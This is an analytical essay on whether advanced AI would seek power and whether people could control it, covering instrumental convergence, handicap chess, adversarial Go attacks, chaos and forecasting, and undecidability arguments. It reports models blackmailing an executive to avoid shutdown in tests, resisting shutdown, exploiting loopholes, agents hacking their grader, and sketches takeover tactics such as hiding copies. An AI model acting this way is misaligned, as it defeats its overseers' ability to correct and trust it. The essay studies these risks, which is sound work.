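The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the thesis on a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two actions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one of them is exterminating humanity, because as many possible desires favour leaving people alone as favour killing them. Pursuing power can also get in the way of a goal. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources would delay the delivery.

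Gallow does find some convergence when one decision leads to another. Sia tends to prefer actions that leave less to chance, often prefers to keep her present desires, and tends to choose actions that give her more choices later. The preference for more choices fits the example of the two doors, but it is not the same as a preference for survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she survives. Playing can give her more choices later, so if her desires are random she is more likely to play, even though each round has a one in six chance of killing her.

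Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. He concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe.

Even the tendency to preserve goals is in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. That may be true of rationality, but a system that compares plans by their predicted results could still reject a change of goal because the change would lead to worse results by its present standards.

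Nobody builds systems with random desires, so Gallow's results don't show that real systems are safe. Training could make a system much less or much more interested in power than Sia. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) looks for power-seeking in versions of a model called OLMo-3 saved at different points in its training. It takes the sensible view that the philosophers' criticisms do not remove the safety concern but do change what its supporters have to demonstrate.

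### Ambition and obstacles

Yann LeCun has long argued that intelligence does not by itself create a wish to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that evolution gave humans a survival instinct and an urge to dominate others. They argued that AI did not evolve that way, so it would have no such urge unless someone built it in. Turner and colleagues cite the article as an example of the view that fears of power-seeking come from imagining machines as people.

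LeCun is right that intelligence and ambition are different things, as the orthogonality thesis also implies. But a machine could resist being switched off without having any ambition, as Omohundro's chess robot would. Russell made this point in an online debate with LeCun, arguing that a robot told to fetch coffee needs no survival instinct to avoid being switched off, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.

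LeCun's reply assumes that designers can write the safeguards into the objective. Developers instead shape the behaviour of today's systems through training, and training for long tasks may favour the behaviour he wants to exclude. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance at each step of meeting an obstacle, such as a missing permission or a session about to expire. If it gives up at the first obstacle, it finishes about 90 percent of ten-step tasks, 37 percent of hundred-step tasks and less than 1 percent of five-hundred-step tasks. The longer the tasks, the more training rewards an agent for getting past obstacles.

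An agent that needs access it doesn't have to finish a task might ask for permission, or it might use a password it found in someone's files. A developer who checks only whether the agent finished the task rewards both. Competition between firms can add to the pressure to reward results, since customers prefer agents that get things done. Training of this kind is a more plausible route to power-seeking than a random choice of goals, but it most directly produces a habit of getting around restrictions. Developers can train against that habit whenever they detect it, and researchers can test how often models behave this way.

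### What models have done in tests

In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment. It gave sixteen leading models, from several companies, access to the email of a fictional business. In the best-known scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

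*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of an account in which Anthropic wrote that models from every major provider it tested had shown some willingness to do harm "when given sufficient autonomy and facing obstacles to their goals". Anthropic attributed this to "deliberate strategic reasoning", not confusion or error, and said it knew of no such case outside experiments.

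Critics called the scenarios contrived. The emails contained little besides the threat and the secret, and the model had few other ways to save itself. Anthropic acknowledged both problems, and said that putting so much important information together might have acted as a hint to use it. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute compared such research to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when scientists read too much into striking anecdotes. Language models are also trained on many thrillers, so the model might have been continuing the scenario as a thriller would.

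One of Anthropic's results counts against the explanation that the model was only playing along with an obvious drama. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55 percent of the time when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 percent when it wrote that it was probably in a test. If it had been playing along, the difference should have gone the other way. Still, what a model writes about its situation is an imperfect guide to how it reaches a decision.

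Other researchers have found models that resist shutdown or evade oversight, though how often the models do so depends heavily on the instructions and the setting.

More ordinary tasks produce much lower rates. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) had seven leading models administer a realistic computer system and checked whether the models tried to protect themselves, gain autonomy, acquire resources, alter their environment or conceal what they were doing. Across 2,800 tasks, and after correcting for scoring errors, they estimated that the models sought power 0 to about 5 percent of the time, depending on the model. Their method detected power-seeking every time they explicitly told models to seek power, which shows that it catches blatant cases but not that it would catch subtle ones.

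Azarm and Wei found other problems more often, including models that exploited loopholes in their tasks and models that resisted changes to their goals. Goal preservation is the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow found some support for.

The different set-ups help explain the gap between 96 percent and 5 percent. Anthropic threatened the models and gave them a way to fight back, while Azarm and Wei gave them routine work. The same model might seek power rarely in its normal job but often when someone is about to replace it. Both findings count against the idea that capable systems seek power in all circumstances, but they do not rule out future systems doing so more often, especially after training on longer tasks.

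A low rate of power-seeking can also be hard to tell from zero. Azarm and Wei's experiment tested each model on an average of 400 tasks. A model that sought power once in every thousand tasks would have about a two in three chance of completing 400 without doing so. If a company gave that model a million similar tasks a day, the model would seek power about a thousand times daily. Most of those attempts would probably be minor, such as keeping a permission it no longer needed, but a company that relied on the test alone would not expect any.

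Anthropic said in 2025 that it knew of no real cases. Since then, OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face and tried to hack their own grader. Access to more computers and control over the scoring would help with almost any scored task, so the incident fits the idea of instrumental convergence better than any staged blackmail. But breaking into a computer to get a better score is very different from trying to keep control of it after the test.

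## How much power intelligence gives in a world that is hard to predict

To keep the computers it had broken into, an AI would have to beat the people who wanted them back. Those who expect the AI to win often compare the contest to a game of chess against a strong program. Anyone can predict that the program will win, but not its exact moves, because a person who could predict those would play as well as the program does.

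Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, explains how both can be true. Suppose an amateur playing chess against Deep Blue estimates the probability of each move it could make next. An imaginary second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The amateur's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but he should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably a good one that he overlooked, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

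Arbital adds that this reasoning can fail in very simple games. In noughts and crosses, a superintelligence could only draw against a careful child. The comparison with chess also assumes that both sides start with equal forces, but humanity would start with nearly all the armies, factories and power stations. Chess players can test how much unequal forces matter by removing some of the stronger player's pieces before the game.

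### Chess without a queen

An amateur can beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, if Stockfish starts without its queen. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes doing this by exchanging pieces at every opportunity. By the usual point values, the human starts with 39 points of pieces against 30, or 30 percent more. Once both sides have lost their bishops and knights, the human has 27 against 18, or 50 percent more, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

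But Stockfish is not designed for such games. Volunteers have built versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, that specialise in playing with a handicap. According to a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, they trained these versions against programs that imitate human players. The training made a large difference. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara played fast games against an ordinary version of Leela that started without a knight. He won six, lost two and drew two. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that in December Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating, won one game, lost six and drew seven against a specialised version with the same handicap.

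The table combines later results from two forum threads, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), and two posts by the project, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Draws count as half a win. Leela usually moved within a second or two, so the time limits mainly affected the humans.

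| Leela's handicap | Time for each player | Opponent | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1 minute | Players with online ratings above 3,000 | 81% of 446 games |
| Queen, with the opponent missing a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 41% of 34 games |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 75% of 59 games |
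| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura | 68% of 14 games |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 71% of 31 games |
| Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Fabiano Caruana, then world number two | 94% of 9 games |
| Knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin | 44% of 8 games |

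In Jerusalem, players with an extra rook won only five of 31 games, despite prize money for winning. Every winner played with at least 97 percent accuracy, as measured by Stockfish. For decades, chess players had taken it for granted that a master with an extra rook would win a slow game.

Extra time to think helped the humans almost as much as extra pieces. After adjusting for the strength of the opponents, the Leela Chess Zero project estimated that the gap between Leela's results in fast and slow games was about 600 rating points when Leela started without a rook. In an ordinary match, a player rated 600 points below an opponent can expect to score about 3 percent. When Leela played without a queen against opponents without a knight, even one extra second a move lowered its performance by more than 100 points. Of the masters who tried that challenge, only Xiong came out ahead.

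Almost anyone can beat the chess engine Leela if its handicap is large enough. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in his life and still beat Leela, after several attempts, when it started without its bishops and knights. The recorded results may also overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning tend to move on to a smaller handicap, while people who keep losing often try again.

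So skill can make up for a surprisingly large but limited shortage of resources, and it can make up for more when the other side has to hurry. A real conflict would differ from these games in ways that help each side. People might not know where an AI's copies were or even that a conflict had begun, whereas a chess player can see the whole board. On the other hand, Leela's handicap versions had played over a million games by December 2025, with no consequences for losing. The first AI to attempt a takeover could not practise in the real world, and people might shut it down after one failure, though that would not protect them from the next AI.

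### How amateurs beat a superhuman Go program

The weaker side can sometimes win without extra resources if it knows of a flaw in the stronger side. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacking program by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, although it played so badly that human amateurs could beat it.

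The attacker let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo failed to detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. KataGo still lost most of its games to the attacker even when it examined ten million positions before each move.

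KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They repeatedly trained a Go program against new attackers, and built another with a different kind of neural network. The defences gave some protection against known attacks. But newly trained attackers won 91 percent of their games against the updated KataGo, 81 percent against the repeatedly trained program and 78 percent against the one with the different network. Most of these attackers used variations on the same ring.

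These results show that a system with superhuman ability need not be hard for weaker opponents to beat. They are less reassuring about a hostile superintelligence. The researchers could play as many games as they liked against a copy that did not learn from its defeats, while a person who lost a ring of stones this way would soon watch for it. Developers can search for similar flaws in their AI systems before releasing them, but people fighting an AI that had escaped might have no copy to study. AI systems could also look for flaws in the programs that people use to guard against them.

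### How quickly small errors grow

Go and chess players know the rules and the exact position. People lack such complete knowledge in most of life, and small gaps in what they know can grow until a forecast is useless. Heninger (2023) gives the example of pinball, where the uncertainty about the ball's path grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round bumper. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty that started at the size of an atom has grown as large as the bumper, and nobody can predict which way the ball will go.

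Systems in which small errors grow exponentially are called chaotic. If a forecaster starts with an error δ and errors grow at a rate λ, the error after a time t is δe^(λt). The forecast remains useful until this reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. That happens at

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

How long a forecast stays useful depends on the logarithm of the initial error, so even enormous improvements in measurement extend it only a little. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) estimates that errors in several AI weather models double about every 1.5 to 2.3 days. The table shows how many days of useful forecast better measurements would add at those rates.

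| Reduction in the initial error | Extra days if errors double every 1.5 days | Extra days if errors double every 2.3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 | 8 |
| 1,000 times | 15 | 23 |
| 1,000,000 times | 30 | 46 |

Even these figures are probably too generous for the real atmosphere. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, explain that very small disturbances grow faster than large ones and then spread to larger scales, so each further improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the last. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and many think it limits day-to-day weather forecasts to about two weeks.

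But people have sometimes been wrong about what can't be predicted. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would need about 10^30 years of data. AI models now do it after training on about forty years of data, and they beat the best physics-based models on many measures. The researchers attribute this success to the training data, which leaves out small, fast movements of the air. The models learn how those movements usually affect large weather systems without reproducing the rapid growth of errors seen in physics-based models. In versions of Pangu-Weather that advance in steps of an hour instead of a day, errors grow much more like those in physics-based models, and useful forecasts last 2 days instead of 9.3.

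It is still unclear whether AI can forecast the weather more than two weeks ahead. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions for the AI model GraphCast until its output matched the weather that had followed. This reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86 percent, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. But they could make these adjustments only because they already knew the later weather. When they gave the same adjusted conditions to Pangu-Weather, another AI model, the improvement never exceeded 21 percent.

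Their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), found that adjusting GraphCast itself worked about as well as adjusting its starting conditions. Part of the original gain may therefore have come from cancelling out GraphCast's own faults. So far, this research shows that GraphCast can produce good month-long forecasts with the right adjustments, but not that anyone could find those adjustments in time to use the forecasts.

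### Predicting people

Some stories about superintelligence depend on predicting people in great detail. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which an AI says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, starting a long chain of events that ends with the AI getting the factories it needs. AI Impacts argues that no intelligence could plan such a chain, because some link in it would be chaotic. Groups of neurons can also behave chaotically, so even a near-perfect copy of a brain might stop matching the original's detailed activity in less than a second.

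That rules out some plans, but much of what people do is predictable without a model of their neurons. An employer can be fairly sure that most of the staff will turn up on Monday. Heninger and Johnson, in *The Power of Intelligence*, think that unpredictability would make people harder to manipulate, especially over long periods. One reader replied that ordinary people already manipulate each other quite well. The chatbots that out-persuaded champion debaters likewise did so by writing more and faster, without having to foresee every reply.

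A person's life is much harder to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave 160 research teams data on more than 4,000 American families. The data covered the first nine years of a child's life, with almost 13,000 pieces of information about each family. The teams had to predict six outcomes from when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job.

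Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11 percent smaller than from guessing the average, and 0.05 means about 3 percent smaller. Complex machine-learning methods did little better than a simple formula that used four facts about each family.

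These results are strong evidence that clever analysis cannot make up for weak data. They don't show that the children's lives were unpredictable in principle. A system that could read a family's messages and bank statements would know things that surveys did not cover. It might also learn from millions of families instead of a few thousand, but it still could not know about a car accident in advance.

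AI systems have become good at forecasting public events. ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with "superforecasters", people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting competitions. Scores are based on the square of the error, so lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. A forecaster who always gave the correct answer a probability of about 72 percent would match the superforecasters' score, and one who always gave it about 68 percent would match GPT-4.5's.

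The institute projected from the trend at the time that the best models would catch up around the end of 2026, with a plausible range of December 2025 to early 2028. If the trend has held, AI is now about as good as the best human forecasters. That would be valuable to anyone who wanted power, because an AI can answer thousands of questions in the time a superforecaster spends on one. But it would not let them see far ahead. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters, found in an earlier study that experts' political predictions were hardly better than chance five years out.

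### Kelly and Cegłowski

Some critics think the idea of superintelligence exaggerates what thinking can do. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions and can't be measured on a single scale. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which most people could not do. On this view, it makes no sense to call a machine "smarter than humans", because each kind of mind is good at different things.

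The argument for takeover doesn't require ranking minds on a single scale, though Kelly is right that they differ in many ways. A decathlete who beats a rival in all ten events is the better athlete however anyone weights the events. Similarly, a superintelligence would be ahead of people on nearly every ability that mattered in a conflict. Being better at something else doesn't help in such a conflict, just as the squirrel's memory doesn't help it when people cut down the forest. Kelly's point applies more strongly to present systems, whose abilities are very uneven, because a plan to take over could fail at whichever step relied on their weakest ability.

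In a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave examples of how people can fail to control less intelligent animals. Stephen Hawking could not have made his cat get into a carrier if it didn't want to. In 1932 Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to kill the emus that were ruining farmers' crops, but the emus scattered and the soldiers gave up.

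These examples show that a cleverer side can lose a particular fight, but they also suggest that it prevails over a longer period. People decide what most pet cats eat, whether they breed and when they see a vet. Australia later changed its method and offered a bounty for emus, which the birds could not counter. Hunters claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934.

Cegłowski also pointed out that human achievements depend on a whole society, so a brilliant mind on a desert island would not accomplish much. This is a good objection to stories in which one isolated machine invents everything it needs, but it applies less to AI systems that run in thousands of copies and can pay people to do physical work.

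### Experiments, time and materials

Kelly also argues that thinking cannot replace experiments. He calls the belief that it can "thinkism". In his view, someone who read everything ever written about cancer still could not cure it by reasoning alone, because the necessary facts are not in the books. Researchers have to grow cells, treat patients and wait to see what happens.

Intelligence can nevertheless reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose a laboratory is looking for one useful material among 1,000 candidates and can test ten at a time, with each round taking a week. Testing them all takes 100 weeks. If an AI can narrow the list to 50 without losing the right one, the search takes at most five weeks, even though the AI cannot shorten each round.

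Protein research supports both Kelly and his critics. Over about fifty years, scientists determined the shapes of fewer than 200,000 proteins by experiment. By 2022 DeepMind's AlphaFold had predicted the shapes of more than 200 million, and for many purposes the predictions were good enough to use without an experiment. But AlphaFold learned from the shapes those earlier experiments had found. A field without such a record might first need years of laboratory work.

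Materials can be a tighter limit than ideas. Physicists understood roughly how an atomic bomb might work by 1940, but the United States needed five more years and vast factories to build one, mostly to produce enough uranium and plutonium. An AI that designed a new weapon would also have to make it, and buying unusual equipment could alert people. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* adds that physics leaves few ways to produce and transport energy, so anything a superintelligence built would probably be something people had at least considered. That would help people recognise a new power plant, but they might still be unable to stop it.

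These limits make a takeover within hours or days much less plausible unless the AI can use factories, weapons and laboratories that already exist. They offer less protection over decades, because people face the same delays. If both sides must wait a year for a factory, the side that chose the better factory still has an advantage.

### Winning without foresight

An advantage over rivals does not require perfect foresight. A casino cannot predict where a roulette ball will land, but on an American wheel it wins an even-money bet on red about 52.6 percent of the time. After 100 equal bets, it is ahead about two times in three. After 10,000, the chance that it is not ahead is less than one in a million. An AI that predicted prices or customers slightly better than its competitors could similarly grow rich without knowing how any one deal would turn out.

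*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would also seem to show that humans cannot achieve anything. People cannot predict the weather a month ahead, but they build roofs and store grain. Control can also replace prediction. A double pendulum swings chaotically, yet fast vibrations can hold it upright. A comment on *You can't predict a game of pinball* says that the better someone can control outcomes, the less they need accurate long-range forecasts. Good pinball players keep the ball in the parts of the table where they can predict its path.

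A planner can also choose actions that work in many possible futures. Suppose an AI hides 20 copies of itself in different places, and people have a 90 percent chance of finding each one. If the searches are independent, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one copy survives, and the AI doesn't need to predict which one. But people are almost certain to find at least one copy, which would alert them to the problem. The searches may also not be independent, since a method that finds one copy may find them all.

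People can plan for uncertainty too, by keeping backups, separating important systems and checking regularly for anything unusual. One participant in the discussion of Heninger and Johnson's article argued that defenders who keep checking and correcting can cancel out small interferences with much less intelligence than it took to plan them. This works only if the defenders notice the interference in time and the attack does not disable them first.

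The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters most for short-term tasks, where detailed prediction is possible, and less for long-term goals, where everyone depends on rules of thumb. As evidence, they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that leaders advised by narrower AI systems could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts doubts this because chief executives may need other qualities, such as charisma, which would explain the Swedish figures without showing that intelligence matters less for long-term goals. It concludes that the advantage of greater intelligence may be smaller than many people expect, but not close to zero.

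Unpredictability is therefore a much greater obstacle to AI seizing power than to AI displacing humans. A company run by AI can lose thousands of deals and still outgrow its competitors. An AI that attempts a coup risks a great deal on one attempt, which a single unexpected event could expose, such as an engineer coming in on a Sunday. A cautious AI would have reason to wait until it had enough resources to survive such surprises, and it could acquire many of those resources by doing useful work for people.

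## Whether people can control a more intelligent system

An AI that did useful work while building up resources would look much like an AI under control to the company running it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that most writing on losing control to AI never defines what people would lose. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. This definition excludes events such as the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does.

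In their account, people in control can choose goals and change them later. They keep checking what is happening, deciding what to do about it and acting. They have enough power to deal with whatever gets in the way (a good thermostat can't keep a building warm if the heater is too small). Whoever does the work has goals that fit theirs. A delivery company can meet all these conditions while setting the routes and schedules and leaving the driving to people who are better at it.

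People can be in control without being the most skilled party or directing every move. Being in control of a situation is also different from controlling an AI. A court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence can lose control of its cases even though no AI has gained control of them. Control also exists at different levels. A minister who cannot follow how a system drafts the budget may still be able to stop using it. The highest level, the ability to change the overall goals and withdraw the machines' authority, matters most for takeover.

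### Limiting abilities and shaping goals

Nick Bostrom divided methods of controlling a superintelligence into those that limit what it can do and those that shape its goals. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarises his examples. Developers could limit a system by isolating it, running it on inferior hardware or setting triggers that shut it down. They could shape its goals by giving it ethical principles or teaching it to stay within modest bounds.

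Limits on a system make it less useful. A machine sealed off from the world can't harm people or help them, and any answer it gives them is a way of influencing them. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) reports general agreement that limits are at best a temporary measure against superintelligence. Good goals would protect people for longer, because nobody has to outwit a system that shares their goals. But mistakes in the goals are harder to notice, since a weak system may behave the same way whether its goals are right or wrong. The two approaches are therefore most useful together, because limits give developers time to find mistakes in the goals.

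### The halting problem

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that perfect containment is mathematically impossible. They start from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no single method can examine every program and always correctly predict whether it will stop or run forever. For example, a program that counts to ten stops, while one that keeps counting upwards does not.

To see why, suppose someone had such a method. A programmer could then write a program that applies the method to its own code, runs forever if the method predicts that it will stop, and stops if the method predicts that it will run forever. The method is wrong either way, so it cannot be perfect.

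Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to harm:

1. Suppose a perfect checker could tell, for every program, whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program P that runs in isolation and cannot harm anyone. Write a new program that runs P and then, if P ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program is harmful if P stops, and harmless if P runs forever.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether P stops. Since this would work for every P, the checker would solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable. So no perfect checker can exist.

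*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, so containing it would require a checker that judges every program correctly. The Max Planck Society, which employs some of the researchers, announced the paper under the title *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

That headline greatly overstates the proof, which does not depend on the machine being intelligent and applies equally to the apps on a phone. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that launching an app won't start a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, which is reasonable but does not follow from the theorem.

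### Judging one program instead of all of them

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), identifies a gap in the original paper's argument. No method can judge the safety of every program, but engineers need to judge only the programs they intend to run. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to judge. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can settle every mathematical statement.

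CSER adds that engineers could design an AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected such restrictions because they think a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change has to be able to compute anything. CSER answers that even the hardest problems people care about are not arbitrary. CSER is right about the logic, but the restriction would be expensive because today's AI agents constantly write and run new code, which is a large part of what customers pay for.

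One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples now counts against their argument. The "busy beaver" problem concerns Turing machines, which are very simple imaginary computers. One version asks how long a machine with a given number of internal states can run before it stops, leaving out machines that never stop. No general method can answer this for every number of states. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that about 40 five-state machines were still unsettled. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled every five-state machine. Its proof covers 181,385,789 machines. Programs that each handle a large family of machines settled all but 13, which needed individual proofs. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps, a result that a researcher predicted in 1990 nobody would ever prove.

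Mathematicians can also determine whether some much larger machines halt. Blanchard and colleagues mention one with 744 states that encodes the Riemann hypothesis, so the computer-checked proof that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 also settled whether that machine halts. But some six-state machines look extremely hard to settle, and a modern AI model is far more complicated than any of them. The theorem does not rule out judging such a model, but doing so could still be too much work for anyone.

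Limiting how long a program runs also avoids the halting problem, because running a program for a million steps shows whether it stops within a million steps. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends building AI from parts with proven properties and forcing it to stop after a fixed time. A neural network that processes one input of fixed length always finishes, so in principle a tester could try every possible input. In practice there are far too many to try, since a message of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, has 2^8,000 possible versions, a number with more than 2,400 digits. The paper also acknowledges that somebody still has to define which outputs are acceptable. Checking that a piece of advice won't hurt anybody is much harder than checking that a number lies between 0 and 1.

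A perfect checker has to approve every safe program and reject every harmful one. Overseers can instead approve only the programs they can show to be safe and refuse the rest. They would reject many harmless programs, but this approach is consistent with Turing's result. Its practical value depends on how much useful work people could get from the approved systems.

AI systems that rewrite themselves are harder to control. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next changes itself. He accepts that this does not make such systems unsafe. People could still examine each change and refuse the ones they could not judge, though this would slow development and put them at a disadvantage against less careful rivals.

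Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first. To judge a general system fully, the supervisor would have to be just as general, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. But a judge does not always need to be as capable as what it judges. The proof checker Lean verified every step of Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although it could never have found the proof itself. This is encouraging, but it works because mathematicians can state exactly what counts as a correct step, which nobody can do for a fair tax system or a good life.

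### Yampolskiy's wider claim

Yampolskiy thinks full control of superintelligence is impossible for reasons that go beyond the halting problem. He distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of how a self-driving car might respond to a passenger who wants it to stop.

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder of the road |
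| Aligned | Works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop |
| Delegated | Takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because exercise would do the passenger good |

As control of a self-driving car moves from explicit to delegated, the car relies more on its own judgement and the passenger decides less. Yampolskiy (2022) argues in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that no point on this scale guarantees both safety and human control: "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both."

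Yampolskiy's argument against explicit control is a paradox. An AI ordered to "Disobey!" disobeys whether it follows the order or refuses, so he concludes that nobody controls it in either case. But a soldier could be given the same order, and nobody would infer that the army was out of control. The paradox shows only that nothing can obey every conceivable order. To control a system, people need it to follow the orders they have reason to give, including orders to stop.

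Yampolskiy is more convincing about delegated control. An adviser that is wiser than people will sometimes want different things than they do. If it acts on its own view, people are no longer in charge, however kind it is. That is a good reason to delegate less, but it does not show that people have to delegate so much. Yampolskiy himself accepts that a compromise between control and autonomy could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk.

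He still insists on certainty because he thinks there is no such thing as partial safety when humanity's existence is at stake. If people have a 1 percent chance of losing control each year, the chance that they lose it within a century is 63 percent, and given enough time it becomes almost certain. But if the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total risk never exceeds 2 percent. Imperfect control therefore makes takeover inevitable only if the annual risk doesn't fall fast enough. That might well happen, since the systems people are trying to control keep getting more capable.

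Yampolskiy's 2020 paper quotes an opposing view from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called the claim that safe AI is impossible "an enormously strong statement" because it covers every possible design for a mind. Yudkowsky also said he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances if people had 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failing. Although he is one of the best-known pessimists about AI, he thinks the problem has a solution, but fears that people will build superintelligence before they find it.

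### When the weaker direct the stronger

Less capable people often direct more capable ones. Shareholders who know no chemistry employ chemists, and patients hire surgeons to do operations they couldn't do themselves. Getting an expert to serve an employer's interests can be difficult, which economists call the principal-agent problem. Yampolskiy quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who describes controlling AI as the superintelligent version of this problem.

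Experts' desire to keep their pay and reputation, the threat of punishment for fraud, and second opinions all help employers control experts, but these methods sometimes fail. Enron's executives hid the company's debts from its shareholders until it collapsed in 2001, and courts later sent several of them to prison. Such punishment requires courts that are more powerful than the offenders. An AI also has no career to protect, though Salib and Goldstein propose that the law give it something to lose. Second opinions are easier to apply to AI, as long as the second AI does not miss the same problems as the first or side with it.

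Developers also have an advantage over employers of human experts. In another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, the AI researchers Everitt and Hutter point out that the designers of an AI decide what its goals are, which no company can do with a chemist. This could make an AI far easier to control than a human expert of equal ability. But so far, training only influences an AI's goals, and developers cannot be sure what goals result.

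Citizens control something much more powerful than themselves when they vote out a government. They can do this partly because they have elections, courts and newspapers, and partly because the state needs taxpayers and soldiers. AI could remove that need (see the argument for displacement), and many governments have escaped their citizens' control even without AI. Dictators eventually die, and their soldiers sometimes change sides, but people could not count on either happening with an AI system that runs as thousands of copies.

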